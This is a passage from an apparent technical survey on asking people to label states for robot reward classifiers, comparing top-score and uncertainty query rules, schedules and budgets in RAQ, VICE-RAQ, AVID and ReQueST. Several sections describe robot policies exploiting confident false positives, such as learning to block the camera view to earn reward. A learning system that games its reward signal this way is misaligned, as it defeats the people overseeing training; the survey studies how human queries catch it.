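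The paper is also inconsistent about how it selects queries. Its introduction describes queries chosen from the classifier's "uncertainty estimates", but the formula and both algorithm listings select the state with the highest score. Somebody who worked from the introduction alone would build the rule that the researchers rejected. In the closing discussion, the researchers suggest that a more intelligent criterion could reduce the number of questions, and they name methods for measuring the classifier's uncertainty, such as Bayesian neural networks, as a promising direction.

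### How many refusals before a success

Under strong assumptions, the top-score rule limits how many failures a person has to reject before seeing a real success. Call a set of similar images a region, for example all images with the forearm in front of the lens. Then assume the following:

- Every failure that outscores a real success belongs to one of $K$ regions.
- A "no" to one image lowers the score of its whole region below that of every real success.
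- Retraining does not push any other failure above a real success.
- The robot reaches at least one real success before each query.
- The person answers correctly.

The person will then reject at most $K$ images before the rule shows a success. At each query, the highest-scoring state is either a real success or a failure that outscores one. Such a failure must come from a region the person has not yet rejected, and each rejection eliminates one of these regions, so none are left after $K$ rejections. In the mug example $K$ is 1, so the success appears at the second question.

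The uncertainty rule has no comparable guarantee. If the robot produces new images with scores near 0.5 in every interval, a false positive with a score of 0.97 may never be shown for labeling.

Each of these assumptions can fail in practice. The robot may not reach any successful state, particularly if the policy has already settled on a false positive. The person then answers "no" every time, however few regions there are. Those answers are still useful in RAQ because they lower the reward for that false positive, but nothing limits how many the person may have to give.

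One "no" may also fail to correct a whole region if the classifier doesn't generalise from that image to similar ones. If correcting a region takes up to $m$ "no" answers, the bound becomes $mK$. Three regions that each need five would use 15 of the 25 questions that Singh and colleagues asked in the real mug-pushing task.

Between queries, the policy trains on the corrected reward and moves towards whatever now scores highest. $K$ must therefore include every misleading region the robot could reach, even those it has not visited yet, and nobody knows this number for camera images. A correction can also lower the scores of real successes that look similar, so failures that used to score below them now score higher. In VICE-RAQ, a "no" answer does not correct the classifier by itself, so the same false positive can score highest again until the classifier has trained on enough examples of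 it from the buffer.

The bound still helps interpret the answers. If the person rejects a series of different tricks, the rule is working through the regions. If they keep rejecting what looks like the same picture, the classifier is not generalising from the answers, and more questions of the same kind will probably be a poor use of the budget.

### The case for ambiguous states

Uncertainty sampling comes from text classification. Lewis and Gale (1994) used it in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers* to assign news headlines to very rare categories. If one headline in a thousand belongs to a category, a random sample of 500 will usually contain none. Their program began with three headlines from the category. In each round it selected four more with scores close to 0.5, two above and two below, added their correct labels and retrained. After 249 rounds it had 999 labelled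 headlines.

They repeated the procedure with the four highest-scoring headlines in each round, which is the same as the top-score rule. Then they tested the classifiers on 51,991 new headlines, using a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision (how many of the accepted headlines belong to the category) with recall (how many of the category's headlines the classifier accepts). The uncertainty rule did better in all ten categories. It scored 0.70 against 0.48 for box-office news, 0.65 against 0.20 for news about Burma, and 0.45 against 0.25 on average.

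Lewis and Gale say that the top-score rule tends to select redundant examples and works less well as the classifier improves. Both problems should also arise with a robot. Once the classifier gives its highest scores to states with the mug on the coaster, and the policy reaches them regularly, each query shows another mug on the coaster. In RAQ, the twentieth "yes" label for such a state adds almost nothing. It helps more in VICE-RAQ, where additional positives offset the growing number of successes in the buffer.

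However, the experiment measured accuracy over a whole collection, which Singh and colleagues say a reward classifier does not need. The headlines were also fixed, and nobody was writing new ones to get a high score. The uncertainty rule's advantage was smaller in the rarer categories, which most resemble the case of a robot that seldom succeeds.

A robot can also deliberately produce ambiguous behaviour and ask about it. *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (Shah, Wadhwania and Shah, 2020) describes teaching a robot arm to set a dinner table. The robot starts from a few demonstrations and assigns a probability to each of several candidate rules for the task. In the paper's example, there are two candidates, and both forbid the fork and require the bowl. The candidate with probability 0.3 also requires the plate to be on the table before the bowl, while the one with probability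 0.7 has no requirement for the plate.

Placing the plate and then the bowl satisfies both candidates, so the robot is certain it is acceptable and would learn nothing by asking. Placing only the bowl is acceptable with probability 0.7, the closest to 0.5 of any execution, so the robot performs that one. The teacher's verdict then shifts the probabilities towards one candidate. A rule that picks the top-scoring execution would always choose the plate and then the bowl.

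In simulation, Shah and colleagues gave the robot two demonstrations and between one and six questions, with 200 runs for each number of questions. Its beliefs ended up closer to the true rule than when it performed random actions and asked about those, or when it received more demonstrations instead. In a study with 27 people, each of whom gave two demonstrations and answered three questions, the robot made no mistakes in its final table settings. The study did not compare the method with a top-score rule. The method also has an advantage over an image classifier because it chooses among explicit rules about a handful of objects, so a probability of 0.7 reflects disagreement between those rules. A network may output 0.5 for a blocked view without that number having any clear meaning.

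### Questions that people cannot answer

The blocked view is the most ambiguous image in the mug example and the least useful one to show, because the person can't see whether the task is done. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues studied this problem in *Asking Easy Questions* (2019), for robots that show a person two movements and ask which is better. In their example, a robot needs to know how fast it should move, between 0 and 10 metres per second. It asks the person to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 because the answer would halve the range of possible speeds, but nobody can see the difference between the two.

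The fault lay in a popular criterion called volume removal, which favours questions expected to rule out as many candidate reward functions as possible. Bıyık and colleagues proved that, as previous work had formulated it, this criterion reaches its maximum when the two movements are identical. They replaced it with information gain. If $q$ is the answer to a question $Q$ and $\omega$ stands for what the person wants, the gain is

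$$H(q \mid Q) - \mathbb{E}_{\omega}\, H(q \mid \omega, Q).$$

The first term measures how unsure the robot is about the person's answer, and the second measures how unsure the person would be when giving it. The best question has an answer that the robot cannot predict but the person can give with confidence. The measure of disagreement among classifiers given above has the same form, with the classifiers in place of the possible values of $\omega$.

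In the mug example, a rough version of this calculation subtracts the person's entropy from the classifier's. If the picture of the blocked view leaves the person equally likely to answer yes or no, the question is worth 1 − 1 = 0 bits. The question about the half-on mug is worth almost a full bit if the person knows the mug must be completely within the coaster. Without such a rule, it is no better than the question about the blocked view, and the person may answer it differently from one day to the next. It makes sense to settle borderline cases like this before training starts.

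Bıyık and colleagues tested the two criteria with 15 people in two simulated tasks and 12 people who watched a real robot. Each person answered 15 questions chosen by each criterion, in random order. They rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three settings. In the simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions. In simulation, the option to answer "about equal" reduced the number of wrong answers.

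The equivalent for single images is a "can't tell" button. The program could discard the image, but for a reward classifier there is a good case for labelling it as a failure. If the robot receives reward while its arm blocks the view, it may learn to block the view. A wrong "no" does little harm, because the robot can still earn its reward by leaving the mug where the camera can see it.

Information gain gives low priority to confident mistakes, which the top-score rule is meant to catch. A question about the mug beside the coaster has an expected gain of only 0.19 bits, because the classifier is confident about that image, though wrong. Disagreement among several classifiers may help with unfamiliar images, such as the forearm in front of the lens, where networks with different starting points need not give similar scores. It helps less when all the classifiers have learned the same mistake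 from the same seed photographs.

The top-score rule also selects some states that are hard to label. The failures it selects are the ones that look most like successes to the classifier, and they may look like successes to the person too, especially in a small image from a bad angle. A mistaken "yes" then confirms the false positive. The person can easily guard against this by looking at the actual table or at a sharper picture from a second camera.

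### Comparisons in document review

Lawyers who search large collections for evidence have tested the two rules more thoroughly than roboticists have. In these searches, a reviewer labels documents as relevant or not, and a classifier trained on the labels helps find the other relevant ones. Cormack and Grossman (2014), in *Evaluation of Machine-Learning Protocols for Technology-Assisted Review in Electronic Discovery*, simulated such searches on eight collections in which 0.25% to 3.92% of the documents were relevant. One procedure showed the reviewer the 1,000 highest-scoring documents in each round until the search was over. The other trained the classifier in each round on the 1,000 documents it was least certain about. Training stopped at some point, and the reviewer then went through the remaining documents from the highest score down.

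The researchers counted how many documents the reviewer had to read to find 75% of the relevant ones. The top-score procedure needed fewer than the uncertainty rule in six collections and tied with it in two. The margins were small, such as 8,000 documents against 10,000 in one collection and 11,000 against 12,000 in another. The comparison also favors the uncertainty rule, because the researchers chose its stopping point with hindsight. When the rule stopped after 2,000 training documents, the reviewer had to read 237,000 documents in one collection, compared with 6,000 under the top-score procedure.

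Cormack and Grossman attribute the apparent conflict with Lewis and Gale's result to the different ways the two experiments measured success. Lewis and Gale counted only how good the final classifier was. In document review, every relevant document the reviewer reads counts as progress, so a question that gets a "yes" is useful even if it doesn't improve the classifier. Cormack and Grossman add that uncertainty sampling also seemed better in their own simulations when training stopped well before the review was complete, though they observed this only informally.

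A robot's reward classifier fits neither case exactly, but VICE-RAQ is closer to document review because a "yes" adds a scarce positive and a "no" adds nothing. However, the robot's classifier has to be good enough to train a policy, while the lawyers could discard theirs after each round. In RAQ, the most useful answer is often a "no" to a confident false positive, and neither experiment measured how useful such an answer is.

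Later studies suggest that the better rule depends on the collection. *On Minimizing Cost in Legal Document Review Workflows* (2021) compared the rules across categories that varied in frequency and difficulty. In 33 of 36 comparisons, the uncertainty rule did better relative to the top-score rule on hard categories than on easy ones. It did worst on easy, rare categories. The top-score rule can select documents whose labels don't improve the classifier when there are many easy positives, but the two rules behave alike when there are few positives.

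*Empirical Evaluations of Active Learning Strategies in Legal Document Review* (2019) reports a similar result. When few documents scored highly, both rules selected mostly the same ones, and random selection did better because it covered a wider range. In other cases, the top-score rule needed many more rounds than either alternative to reach its best performance, because it kept choosing documents similar to those it already had.

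A robot starting to learn to push a mug onto a coaster is like the easy and rare categories, because success is uncommon but fairly easy to recognise. As the policy improves, success becomes common, and the classifier mostly has left to learn the hard boundary between a mug that is fully on the coaster and one that isn't. If the analogy holds, the top-score rule should lose its advantage over the course of a run. But legal documents don't change in response to the classifier, as a robot's behaviour does, so the analogy leaves out exploitation, which is the strongest reason for using the rule on a robot.

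### Combining the rules

In 2014, Daniel and colleagues combined the two ideas in a system that asked about the most promising attempt only if its model's prediction for that attempt was uncertain. This avoids asking people to label many similar pictures of a mug on a coaster, but it depends on accurate uncertainty estimates. If an image classifier gives a false positive a score of 0.97, the system would skip that picture, even though its label would be the most useful.

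Another option is to divide the questions between the rules. Lu, Van der Merwe and Hermans (2020), in *Multi-Fingered Active Grasp Learning*, did this for a four-fingered robot hand, using a bandit algorithm, which repeatedly chooses among several options and favours those that have paid off so far. It had three options:

- the grasp with the highest predicted chance of success;
- the grasp whose outcome the classifier was least sure of, with an extra term to keep it close to familiar grasps;
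- a grasp unlike those in the existing data.

The algorithm had the option of choosing the most promising grasp because successes were scarce. Only 11% of the grasps in an earlier data set had worked. Over 128 rounds of simulated grasping, the algorithm chose the most promising grasp 933 times, the most uncertain 522 times and the most unusual 597 times.

On the real hand, the resulting model succeeded in 20 of 40 attempts. The model it started from, trained on 4,578 grasps from a conventional planner, succeeded in 13. A third model, trained on 8,988 grasps from the planner, succeeded in 21. Training on the mixture of about 6,600 grasps therefore worked nearly as well as training on the larger data set.

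This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about how to mix the rules. Lu and colleagues did not test any of the three options alone. They also adjusted the options' payoffs by hand into a similar range, which affected how often the algorithm chose each. The payoffs measured how promising, uncertain or unusual a grasp was, not how much its label improved the classifier. A simulator, rather than a person, determined whether each grasp had worked. ReQueST, a method that asks about imagined states before the robot acts, also mixes several kinds of query, including states with high predicted reward and states on which its reward models disagree.

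The top-score rule is a sensible default for RAQ while the policy is still finding new tricks, because nothing else in the method removes confident false positives. Once most answers are "yes", more top-score questions add little information. Some questions could then use images that show the coaster and score near 0.5, so that the classifier learns to distinguish a mug half on the coaster from a real success. Some top-score questions should continue, since the policy can find a new trick at any time.

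In VICE-RAQ, the top-score rule works well for a task with one kind of success, because the rule will usually show that success while its score is still high. If a task can succeed in several ways, it is probably worth reserving some questions for states with lower scores, or for images that look unlike any the person has accepted. Here, a score near 0.5 means that a state is about equally common among the positives and in the buffer. A success that is gradually losing its high score will pass through this range, which is a good time to ask about it.

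The uncertainty rule makes most sense when the classifier will be used beyond the current run, such as to judge other policies or detect failures after training. It then needs to be accurate on states that the current policy never tries to reach, and the states that earned this policy high reward are a poor sample of those.

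## Deciding when to ask and how many labels to budget

The top-score rule compares only the states the robot has reached since the last query, so its choice depends on when the program queries the person. Short intervals require more answers from the person, while long ones give the policy more time to exploit a false positive before anyone sees it. The program can send queries at fixed intervals or whenever a score passes a threshold.

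### Asking on a fixed schedule

In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, the researchers estimated how long a run would take, decided how many questions they were willing to answer, and spaced the questions evenly over the run. They report that this was sufficient. The last two columns below follow from their figures for the real robot.

| Task | Steps | Duration | Interval | Queries | States labelled | Time between queries |
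|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 6,200 | 90 min | 250 steps | 25 | 0.40% | 3.6 min |
| Drape a cloth over a box | 25,000 | 4 h | 500 steps | 50 | 0.20% | 4.8 min |
| Put a book on a shelf | 19,000 | 3 h | 250 steps | 75 | 0.39% | 2.4 min |

With an even schedule, the person knows when the next question is due and can do something else in between. The number of questions also stays the same however wrong the classifier is. But some questions will have predictable answers. If the mug first reaches the coaster 40 minutes into a 90-minute run, the answer to each of the first 11 of the 25 questions can only be "no". In RAQ, those answers still lower the scores of the failures the classifier rated highest, but in VICE-RAQ they change nothing, so 44% of the budget is used before the first useful answer.

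An interval between questions, counted in steps, does not transfer from one setting to another. In simulation, Singh and colleagues asked once every 25,000 steps for pushing, every 10,000 for opening a door and every 1,000 for picking up a ball. The whole cloth-draping run on the real robot took 25,000 steps, or four hours, so using the simulated pushing interval there would mean asking only one question.

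It also makes sense to update the classifier at least once between questions. In the simulated experiments, the program updated the classifier every 1,000 steps. If VICE-RAQ asked a question every 250 steps with that setting, it would choose four questions in a row with the same classifier, and they would probably show similar pictures.

A schedule can also slow down over time. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. A reward model learned from the choices while the policy trained on its output. For simulated robots, a quarter of the comparisons came from an untrained policy. After $T$ frames of training, the labelling rate followed

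$$\frac{2 \times 10^6}{T + 2 \times 10^6},$$

which falls to half after 2 million frames and to a third after 4 million. This gave the policy a usable reward early on and left some labels for the states it would reach later.

Christiano and colleagues also tried collecting all the labels at the start, and performance was poor. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies. This is good evidence for asking throughout training, although in that test a program computed the labels from the game's true reward.

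Asking many questions early works better with comparisons than with yes-or-no questions. One of two failed attempts is often better than the other, so the reward model can learn from the answer even if neither came close. Singh and colleagues are less optimistic, pointing out that early attempts may all be equally bad. A yes-or-no question about an untrained arm nearly always gets a "no", so for VICE-RAQ it makes more sense to ask few questions until the first success and more afterwards.

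### Asking when the score is high

*AVID* (Smith, Dhawan and colleagues, 2019) uses the classifier's score to decide when to ask. It trains a robot arm to do a multi-stage task from videos of a person doing it. An image-translation network redraws the videos with a robot in place of the person. The user marks the frame where each stage ends, and these frames become the positive examples for that stage's own success classifier. Making coffee has three stages and used 30 videos, so each of its classifiers started with 30 positives. Retrieving a cup from a drawer has five stages and used 20 videos.

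Training then follows a loop:

1. The robot attempts the current stage. It plans its movements with a learned model of its surroundings, using the log-score of the stage's classifier as the reward.
2. At the end of the attempt, the program checks whether the last image scores above 0.8.
3. If it does not, the robot asks nothing. It tries to return to the start of the stage, guided by the previous stage's classifier, and then tries again. It makes at most three attempts in a row.
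4. If the score is above 0.8, the robot stops and the person presses a key for success or failure.
5. A "yes" adds the image to the stage's positives, and the robot goes on to the next stage.
6. A "no" leaves the image among the negatives. The robot then moves at random near the state it has reached, with several more questions to the person, before it resets.

Each rejection adds a single image in RAQ, whereas AVID follows a "no" with extra questions, which provide several labels from the region where the classifier has just made a mistake.

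In *PAKT*, any score above the threshold earns the reward without a human check, whereas in AVID a person is asked to label the state. The person therefore catches a false positive at the end of the first attempt that reaches it.

Smith and colleagues pressed a key 131 times for the coffee task and 126 times for the cup task. Training took about an hour for each, so the person answered roughly every 28 seconds. The robot trained on 3,015 images in the first task and 1,740 in the second, so 4.3% and 7.2% of the images had an answer. Both shares are more than ten times the share in Singh and colleagues' experiments. The difference is smaller per classifier. The coffee task took about 44 key presses per stage and the cup task about 25, both within the range of 25 to 75 that Singh and colleagues used for a whole task.

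The total number of labels is hard to predict because it depends on how the robot behaves. When a joint of the 2014 robot hand broke, the robot asked questions much more often, which would not have happened on a fixed schedule.

### When the classifier is too generous or too strict

The load on the person follows from a short calculation. Let $n$ be the number of attempts per hour and $p$ the share of them that succeed. Let $t$ be the share of successes that score above the threshold, and $f$ the share of failures that do. Leaving out the extra questions after a "no", the expected number of questions per hour is

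$$n\,[\,p\,t + (1-p)\,f\,].$$

*Intrinsic Robot Rewarding* (2026) proposes targets of at least 90% for $t$ and at most 2% for $f$ in a model that judges robot success. The table compares a classifier that just meets these targets with one that is too generous and one that is too strict, for a robot that makes 120 attempts an hour. The number of attempts and the generous and strict classifiers are made up for illustration.

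| Classifier | $t$ | $f$ | Questions per hour at 10% success | Questions per hour at 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too generous | 100% | 40% | 55 | 106 |
| Meets the targets | 90% | 2% | 13 | 87 |
| Too strict | 20% | 1% | 3 | 19 |

Early in training, the generous classifier triggers 55 questions an hour, and the person answers "no" to 43 of them. Answering so many is tiring, but the person labels each false positive as soon as it occurs, and the number of questions falls as the classifier improves. On a fixed schedule of one question every 2.4 minutes, the person would get 25 an hour regardless of the classifier's errors. The person would see at most 25 of the 43 false positives, and the policy could train on each one for up to 2.4 minutes before the next question.

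A strict classifier is a bigger problem for the trigger. The robot succeeds 12 times in the first hour, but only two or three of those successes score above the threshold. It undoes the other nine or ten and tries again without asking the person about them. Their images also go into the data AVID uses for negatives, so further training can lower the scores of similar successes even more. On a fixed schedule, the top-score rule shows the person the highest-scoring recent state, even if it scores only 0.3. If that state is a success, a "yes" starts to correct the classifier.

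For this reason, a fixed threshold works badly for VICE-RAQ. In the earlier bookshelf example, a book in the left-hand slot scored 0.20. Raising that score above 0.8 would take 19 "yes" answers, but a robot that asked only about states scoring above 0.8 would never get the first one. Even if all the positives show the same kind of success, its score drops below 0.8 once it makes up more than a quarter of the buffer, so the questions would stop just as the robot was getting good at the task.

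At an 80% success rate, the classifier that meets the targets still causes 87 questions an hour, and nearly all the answers are "yes". In AVID these answers are useful, because each one confirms that the robot can start the next stage from the right place. If the drawer is still closed, the robot would waste time practising how to pick up the cup inside it. In a task with one stage, most of these late questions would only interrupt the person.

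Attempts that end without a question are worth recording too. Smith and colleagues plotted the shares of attempts that ended in a "yes", a "no" or no question, over a rolling window of ten attempts. If most attempts end without a question even though the robot is visibly succeeding, the threshold is too high or the classifier is too strict.

The program could also combine the two timings. It would ask about the highest-scoring state every few minutes, and add a question whenever an attempt ends above the threshold, with at most one extra question per minute. The scheduled questions would find successes that score too low, and the extra ones would catch false positives early. Neither Singh and colleagues nor Smith and colleagues report results for this combination or for any timing other than their own.

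### How much people supplied

The next table lists the human input for these systems and for two earlier ones that researchers often compare them with.

| System and task | Before training | During training |
|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues, mug | 80 images of success | 25 yes-or-no answers |
| Singh and colleagues, cloth | 80 images of success | 50 yes-or-no answers |
| Singh and colleagues, book | 80 images of success | 75 yes-or-no answers |
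| Smith and colleagues, coffee | 30 videos | 131 key presses |
| Smith and colleagues, cup | 20 videos | 126 key presses |
| Fu and colleagues, simulated maze | 1,000 success states | None |
| Fu and colleagues, simulated pushing | 10,000 success states | None |
| VICE with images, by Singh and colleagues' estimate | About 50,000 images | None |
| Christiano and colleagues, simulated robots | None | 700 comparisons, a quarter of them from an untrained policy |
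| Christiano and colleagues, backflip | None | 900 comparisons |
| Christiano and colleagues, Atari games | None | 5,500 comparisons |

Two of the usual comparisons rely on label counts that don't fully match the original papers. Singh and colleagues estimate 50,000 goal images for VICE, which is five times the largest number in the original experiments. For pushing an object to a target, VICE-RAQ therefore used about 100 times fewer labels than VICE (105 against 10,000), rather than nearly 500 times fewer. They also estimate about one thousand queries for the preference-learning work, which is close to the numbers for the simulated robots, but the Atari games took more than five times as many.

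Later systems that collect their labels before training fall between these extremes. *HACTS* (2025) used about 1,200 labelled examples to teach a robot to close a bin, and *CriticHack* trained its success classifiers on 392 to 2,536 labels from a simulator.

These totals are what people supplied, which may be more or less than the tasks required. Singh and colleagues do not report runs of the same task with different numbers of questions. Their robot also learned to drape the cloth using VICE without any questions, so the 50 questions for that task may have been unnecessary.

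Christiano and colleagues varied the number of comparisons, which were labelled by a program that made no mistakes. With 700 comparisons, the simulated robots nearly matched policies trained on the true reward, and with 1,400 they did slightly better. On most of the robot tasks, people's answers were between half as efficient and just as efficient as the program's. In the Atari games, they often did only as well as 40% fewer of the program's labels. A budget based on simulated answers therefore needs some extra labels. Part of the loss may come from timing, because the contractors labelled at an uneven rate and so may have concentrated their answers on a narrow range of situations.

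### Why the counts are not interchangeable

The labels in the table take very different amounts of time. Christiano and colleagues' contractors needed 3 to 5 seconds per comparison, so 700 comparisons took 35 to 58 minutes. Each AVID video took about 40 seconds for the coffee task and a minute for the cup task. Somebody has to arrange the objects before taking a seed photograph.

Long recordings take even longer to label. *ARM* (2026) compared two ways of marking progress in robot recordings, with five annotators. In an eight-hour shift, an annotator finished 250 samples by choosing among three values (+1, 0 and −1), or 100 by marking exactly where each subtask began and ended. The three-value method therefore took about two minutes per sample, roughly 30 times as long as comparing two short clips.

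A higher label count can mean less work per label. Christiano and colleagues collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as earlier studies that asked people to judge whole attempts, but used less than ten times as much human time. They also found that one comparison of clips gave the reward model more information than one comparison of single frames, and that people needed a while to understand even a very short clip. A still picture makes it easy to judge whether a mug is on a coaster, but not whether the mug is sliding.

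The effect of an answer also depends on the method. A "no" has no effect in VICE-RAQ, but in AVID it determines what the robot does next. A comparison ranks two clips but doesn't establish that either shows success.

*Intrinsic Robot Rewarding* proposes measuring human effort in time instead, including demonstrations, calibration, scoring, audits, resets and recovery from errors. This is a better basis for comparison, but it still leaves out the time spent waiting between questions. At 5 seconds per answer, the 75 questions for the bookshelf take about 6 minutes of work, but someone has to be available every 2.4 minutes for three hours.

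If a program asks on a schedule, the robot can keep practising until the person answers, but a late answer means more practice on an uncorrected reward. Christiano and colleagues ran the policy, the labelling and the training of the reward model in parallel. Even so, they attribute the uneven progress of one simulated robot to a contractor who departed from the usual labelling schedule. AVID has to wait for each answer, because the answer determines whether the robot resets or goes on to the next stage.

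*One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu et al., 2026) describes a "human bottleneck" in methods where a person watches the robot and takes over when it goes wrong. Fatigue, delays and cost limit how long such training can last. Answering a question every few minutes is less demanding than constant supervision, but a question every 28 seconds leaves the person little time for anything else.

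### A budget for a three-hour task

Suppose a robot uses VICE-RAQ to learn to hang a mug on a rack. It takes about 100 steps a minute, as in the bookshelf run, so three hours give 18,000 steps. The user spends 20 minutes taking 80 seed photographs, at 15 seconds each.

The number of questions depends mainly on the successes that the photographs do not show. With the simplified classifier from the bookshelf example, a kind of success that makes up a share $u$ of the buffer reaches a score $D$ if its share of the positives is

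$$c = \frac{u\,D}{1-D}.$$

If $n$ of the $N$ seed photographs already show it, the number of "yes" answers it needs is

$$k = \frac{cN - n}{1-c}.$$

Suppose the robot discovers two ways of hanging the mug that appear in no photograph, and each makes up 10% of the buffer by the end. For the classifier to score each at 0.5, each must also make up 10% of the positives. One alone would need 9 "yes" answers, but both together need 20, because they must make up 20 of 100 positives.

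Many questions will show a success that the photographs already cover, since those tend to score highest. If one question in three shows one of the new kinds of success, getting 20 useful answers takes 60 questions. Another 5 can check on the robot before its first success, and 10 more can stay in reserve in case its behaviour suddenly changes. The total is 75 questions, the same number Singh and colleagues used for the bookshelf, and covers 0.42% of the states.

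The schedule could then look like this:

| Period | Questions | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| First 30 minutes | 5 | 6 min (600 steps) |
| Remaining 150 minutes | 60 | 2.5 min (250 steps) |
| Any time | 10 | When needed |

If the first "yes" comes early, the program should switch to the shorter interval at once. At 5 seconds per answer, the questions take about 6 minutes. Including the photographs, the user does 26 minutes of work and stays near the robot for three hours.

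The estimate depends heavily on how often the robot succeeds. If each new kind of success makes up 20% of the buffer instead of 10%, the two kinds together need 54 "yes" answers to keep a score of 0.5. If one answer in three is "yes", that takes 162 questions, or one every 56 seconds after the first half hour. The user could instead accept a score of 0.33, which again needs only 20 "yes" answers.

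Photographs can also replace many of the questions. After first answering "yes" to a new way of hanging the mug, the person can pause the robot, hang the mug that way and take ten pictures of it from slightly different positions. This takes two or three minutes, and the pictures have the same effect on the classifier as ten "yes" answers.

With RAQ, the user would also need to supply some failures at the start. They could spread the 75 questions evenly, one every 2.4 minutes, because early "no" answers correct the classifier. A three-stage task would need about 75 to 130 answers at AVID's rates per stage. In AVID's experiments such answers came about twice a minute, so the user should expect to stay at the keyboard throughout training.

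## Asking about imagined states before the robot acts

In RAQ, VICE-RAQ and AVID, a person can reject a false positive only after the robot has reached it. With a mug and a coaster, that wastes a few minutes of practice, but a car may be wrecked if it has to leave the road before anyone can label the picture. ReQueST, short for reward query synthesis via trajectory optimisation, generates the pictures instead. In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) train a model that predicts how the environment responds to actions, search it for situations worth asking about, and show those to the user. The agent starts to pursue the learned reward only after the user has finished labelling.

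### The ReQueST loop

1. The agent moves at random and records what happens. Nobody labels anything yet.
2. The program trains a generative model on the recordings. One part produces plausible starting states. The other part, the dynamics model, predicts the next state from the current state and action. For camera images, an encoder compresses each picture into a short list of numbers, and a decoder turns such a list back into a picture.
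3. The user supplies and labels a few imperfect demonstrations.
4. For each of four query objectives, the program searches for an imagined trajectory (a sequence of states and actions) that does well on the objective and is probable under the generative model.
5. The user labels every transition in the trajectory as good, unsafe or neutral.
6. An ensemble of four reward classifiers trains on all the labels so far, each from a different random starting point.
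7. Steps 4 to 6 repeat until the user is satisfied with what the classifiers have learned.
8. The agent starts work in the real environment. It uses the dynamics model to plan the actions with the highest predicted reward, carries out the first one and plans again. Engineers call this model predictive control.

The predicted reward of a transition from state $s$ to $s'$ under action $a$ is

$$\hat{R}(s,a,s') = \sum_{c} \bar{p}(c \mid s,a,s')\, R_c,$$

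where $c$ is one of the three labels, $\bar{p}$ is the average output of the four classifiers and $R_c$ is a constant that the designers choose. In a navigation task the constants were 1 for good, 0 for neutral and −10 for unsafe. A position that is 90% likely to be the goal and 10% likely to be a trap therefore has a predicted reward of −0.1, so the agent would rather stay where it is.

Step 4 solves

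$$\tau_{\text{query}} = \arg\max_{\tau}\; J(\tau) + \lambda \log p_\phi(\tau).$$

$J$ is the query objective. The second term measures realism. In it, $p_\phi(\tau)$ is the probability of the trajectory under the generative model, which is proportional to the probability of its starting state times the probability of each later state given the previous state and the action. The constant $\lambda$ sets how much realism matters. The search keeps the networks fixed and changes the imagined trajectory in small steps that increase the total.

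### Four objectives for a query

Ideally, the program would choose the question whose answer most improves the deployed agent. Nobody can compute that improvement for realistic problems, so Reddy and colleagues use four substitute criteria and generate a separate trajectory for each.

The high-reward objective is the total predicted reward,

$$J_+(\tau) = \sum_{(s,a,s') \in \tau} \hat{R}(s,a,s').$$

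Like the top-score rule, this search is meant to find false positives. The top-score rule can choose only among states the robot has visited, but this search covers anything the generative model can represent.

The disagreement objective is

$$J_u(\tau) = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big[ H(\bar{p}_t) - \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} H(p_{i,t}) \Big],$$

where $T$ is the number of transitions in the trajectory, $m$ is the number of classifiers, $p_{i,t}$ is the output of classifier $i$ for transition $t$, and $\bar{p}_t$ is the average of those outputs. The expression in brackets is the measure of disagreement given earlier for the uncertainty rule, now with three labels instead of two. Reddy and colleagues write it in an equivalent form, as the classifiers' average Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another) from their mean output.

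The low-reward objective is $J_- = -J_+$. It produces states that the classifiers classify as unsafe, so that the user can confirm or correct the classification. Ordinary experience contains few such states, so these queries help balance the training data.

The novelty objective, $J_n$, favours trajectories far from everything the user has labelled, whatever their predicted reward. The program compares encoded states in pairs. An exact match contributes −1 and a very distant pair almost 0, so moving a state further away gains little once it is unlike the rest. Reddy and colleagues expected this objective to help most at the beginning, when the four classifiers have too few labels to give good uncertainty estimates.

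### A false positive beyond the goal

In the navigation task, the agent is a point on a square map. It has to reach a small circular goal in the lower left and stay out of a trap in the upper right. During training it starts in the lower-left corner. In the test it starts in the upper-right corner, close to the trap, and has to get around it. Each query shows one position from anywhere on the map.

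The demonstrations contained many neutral positions on the way to the goal and a few good ones inside it. Since the goal lay up and to the right of the starting corner, the classifiers also rated positions further in that direction as good. The first high-reward queries therefore fell in the upper-right corner of the map, far beyond the goal. The user labelled them neutral, which corrected the error before any agent had acted on it.

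After a few more rounds, the high-reward queries fell inside the goal and the low-reward queries inside the trap. The disagreement queries were around the edges of both regions and refined the classifiers' estimate of each shape. The novelty queries were in the corners of the map and showed that neither region extended that far.

Reddy and colleagues compared asking about imagined states with two ways of labelling real behaviour. In one, the agent pursued the current reward in the training environment and the user labelled what it did, which is close to RAQ. In the other, the agent moved at random. Neither corrected the false positive beyond the goal, probably because an agent that starts next to the goal doesn't need to go past it. Such an error does little harm until the agent starts somewhere else.

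### Results with simulated users

The researchers ran experiments in three domains, with three random seeds each. A program with access to the correct answers took the place of a human user, so the labels contained no errors from fatigue or misread pictures.

| Task | Training | Test | Result against labelling real behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising handwritten digits | Digits 5 to 9 | Digits 0 to 4 | ReQueST better |
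| Navigation | Start near the goal | Start near the trap | ReQueST better; the others never succeeded |
| Car racing from images | Same conditions as the test | Same conditions as training | ReQueST better |

In navigation, ReQueST learned to classify every unsafe state correctly, and its agent never entered the trap. Agents trained on real behaviour crashed in 75% of attempts. But the researchers acknowledge that the experiment's design nearly guarantees this result. An agent that starts near the goal rarely sees the trap, so a user who labels only what the agent does has little chance to mark the trap as unsafe.

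The digit experiment has a similar problem. The generative model had trained on all ten digits, so ReQueST could show the user a 3, while the method that labelled real examples could choose only from the digits 5 to 9. Part of ReQueST's advantage therefore came from access to the test digits, and the experiment can't separate this from the benefit of choosing good questions.

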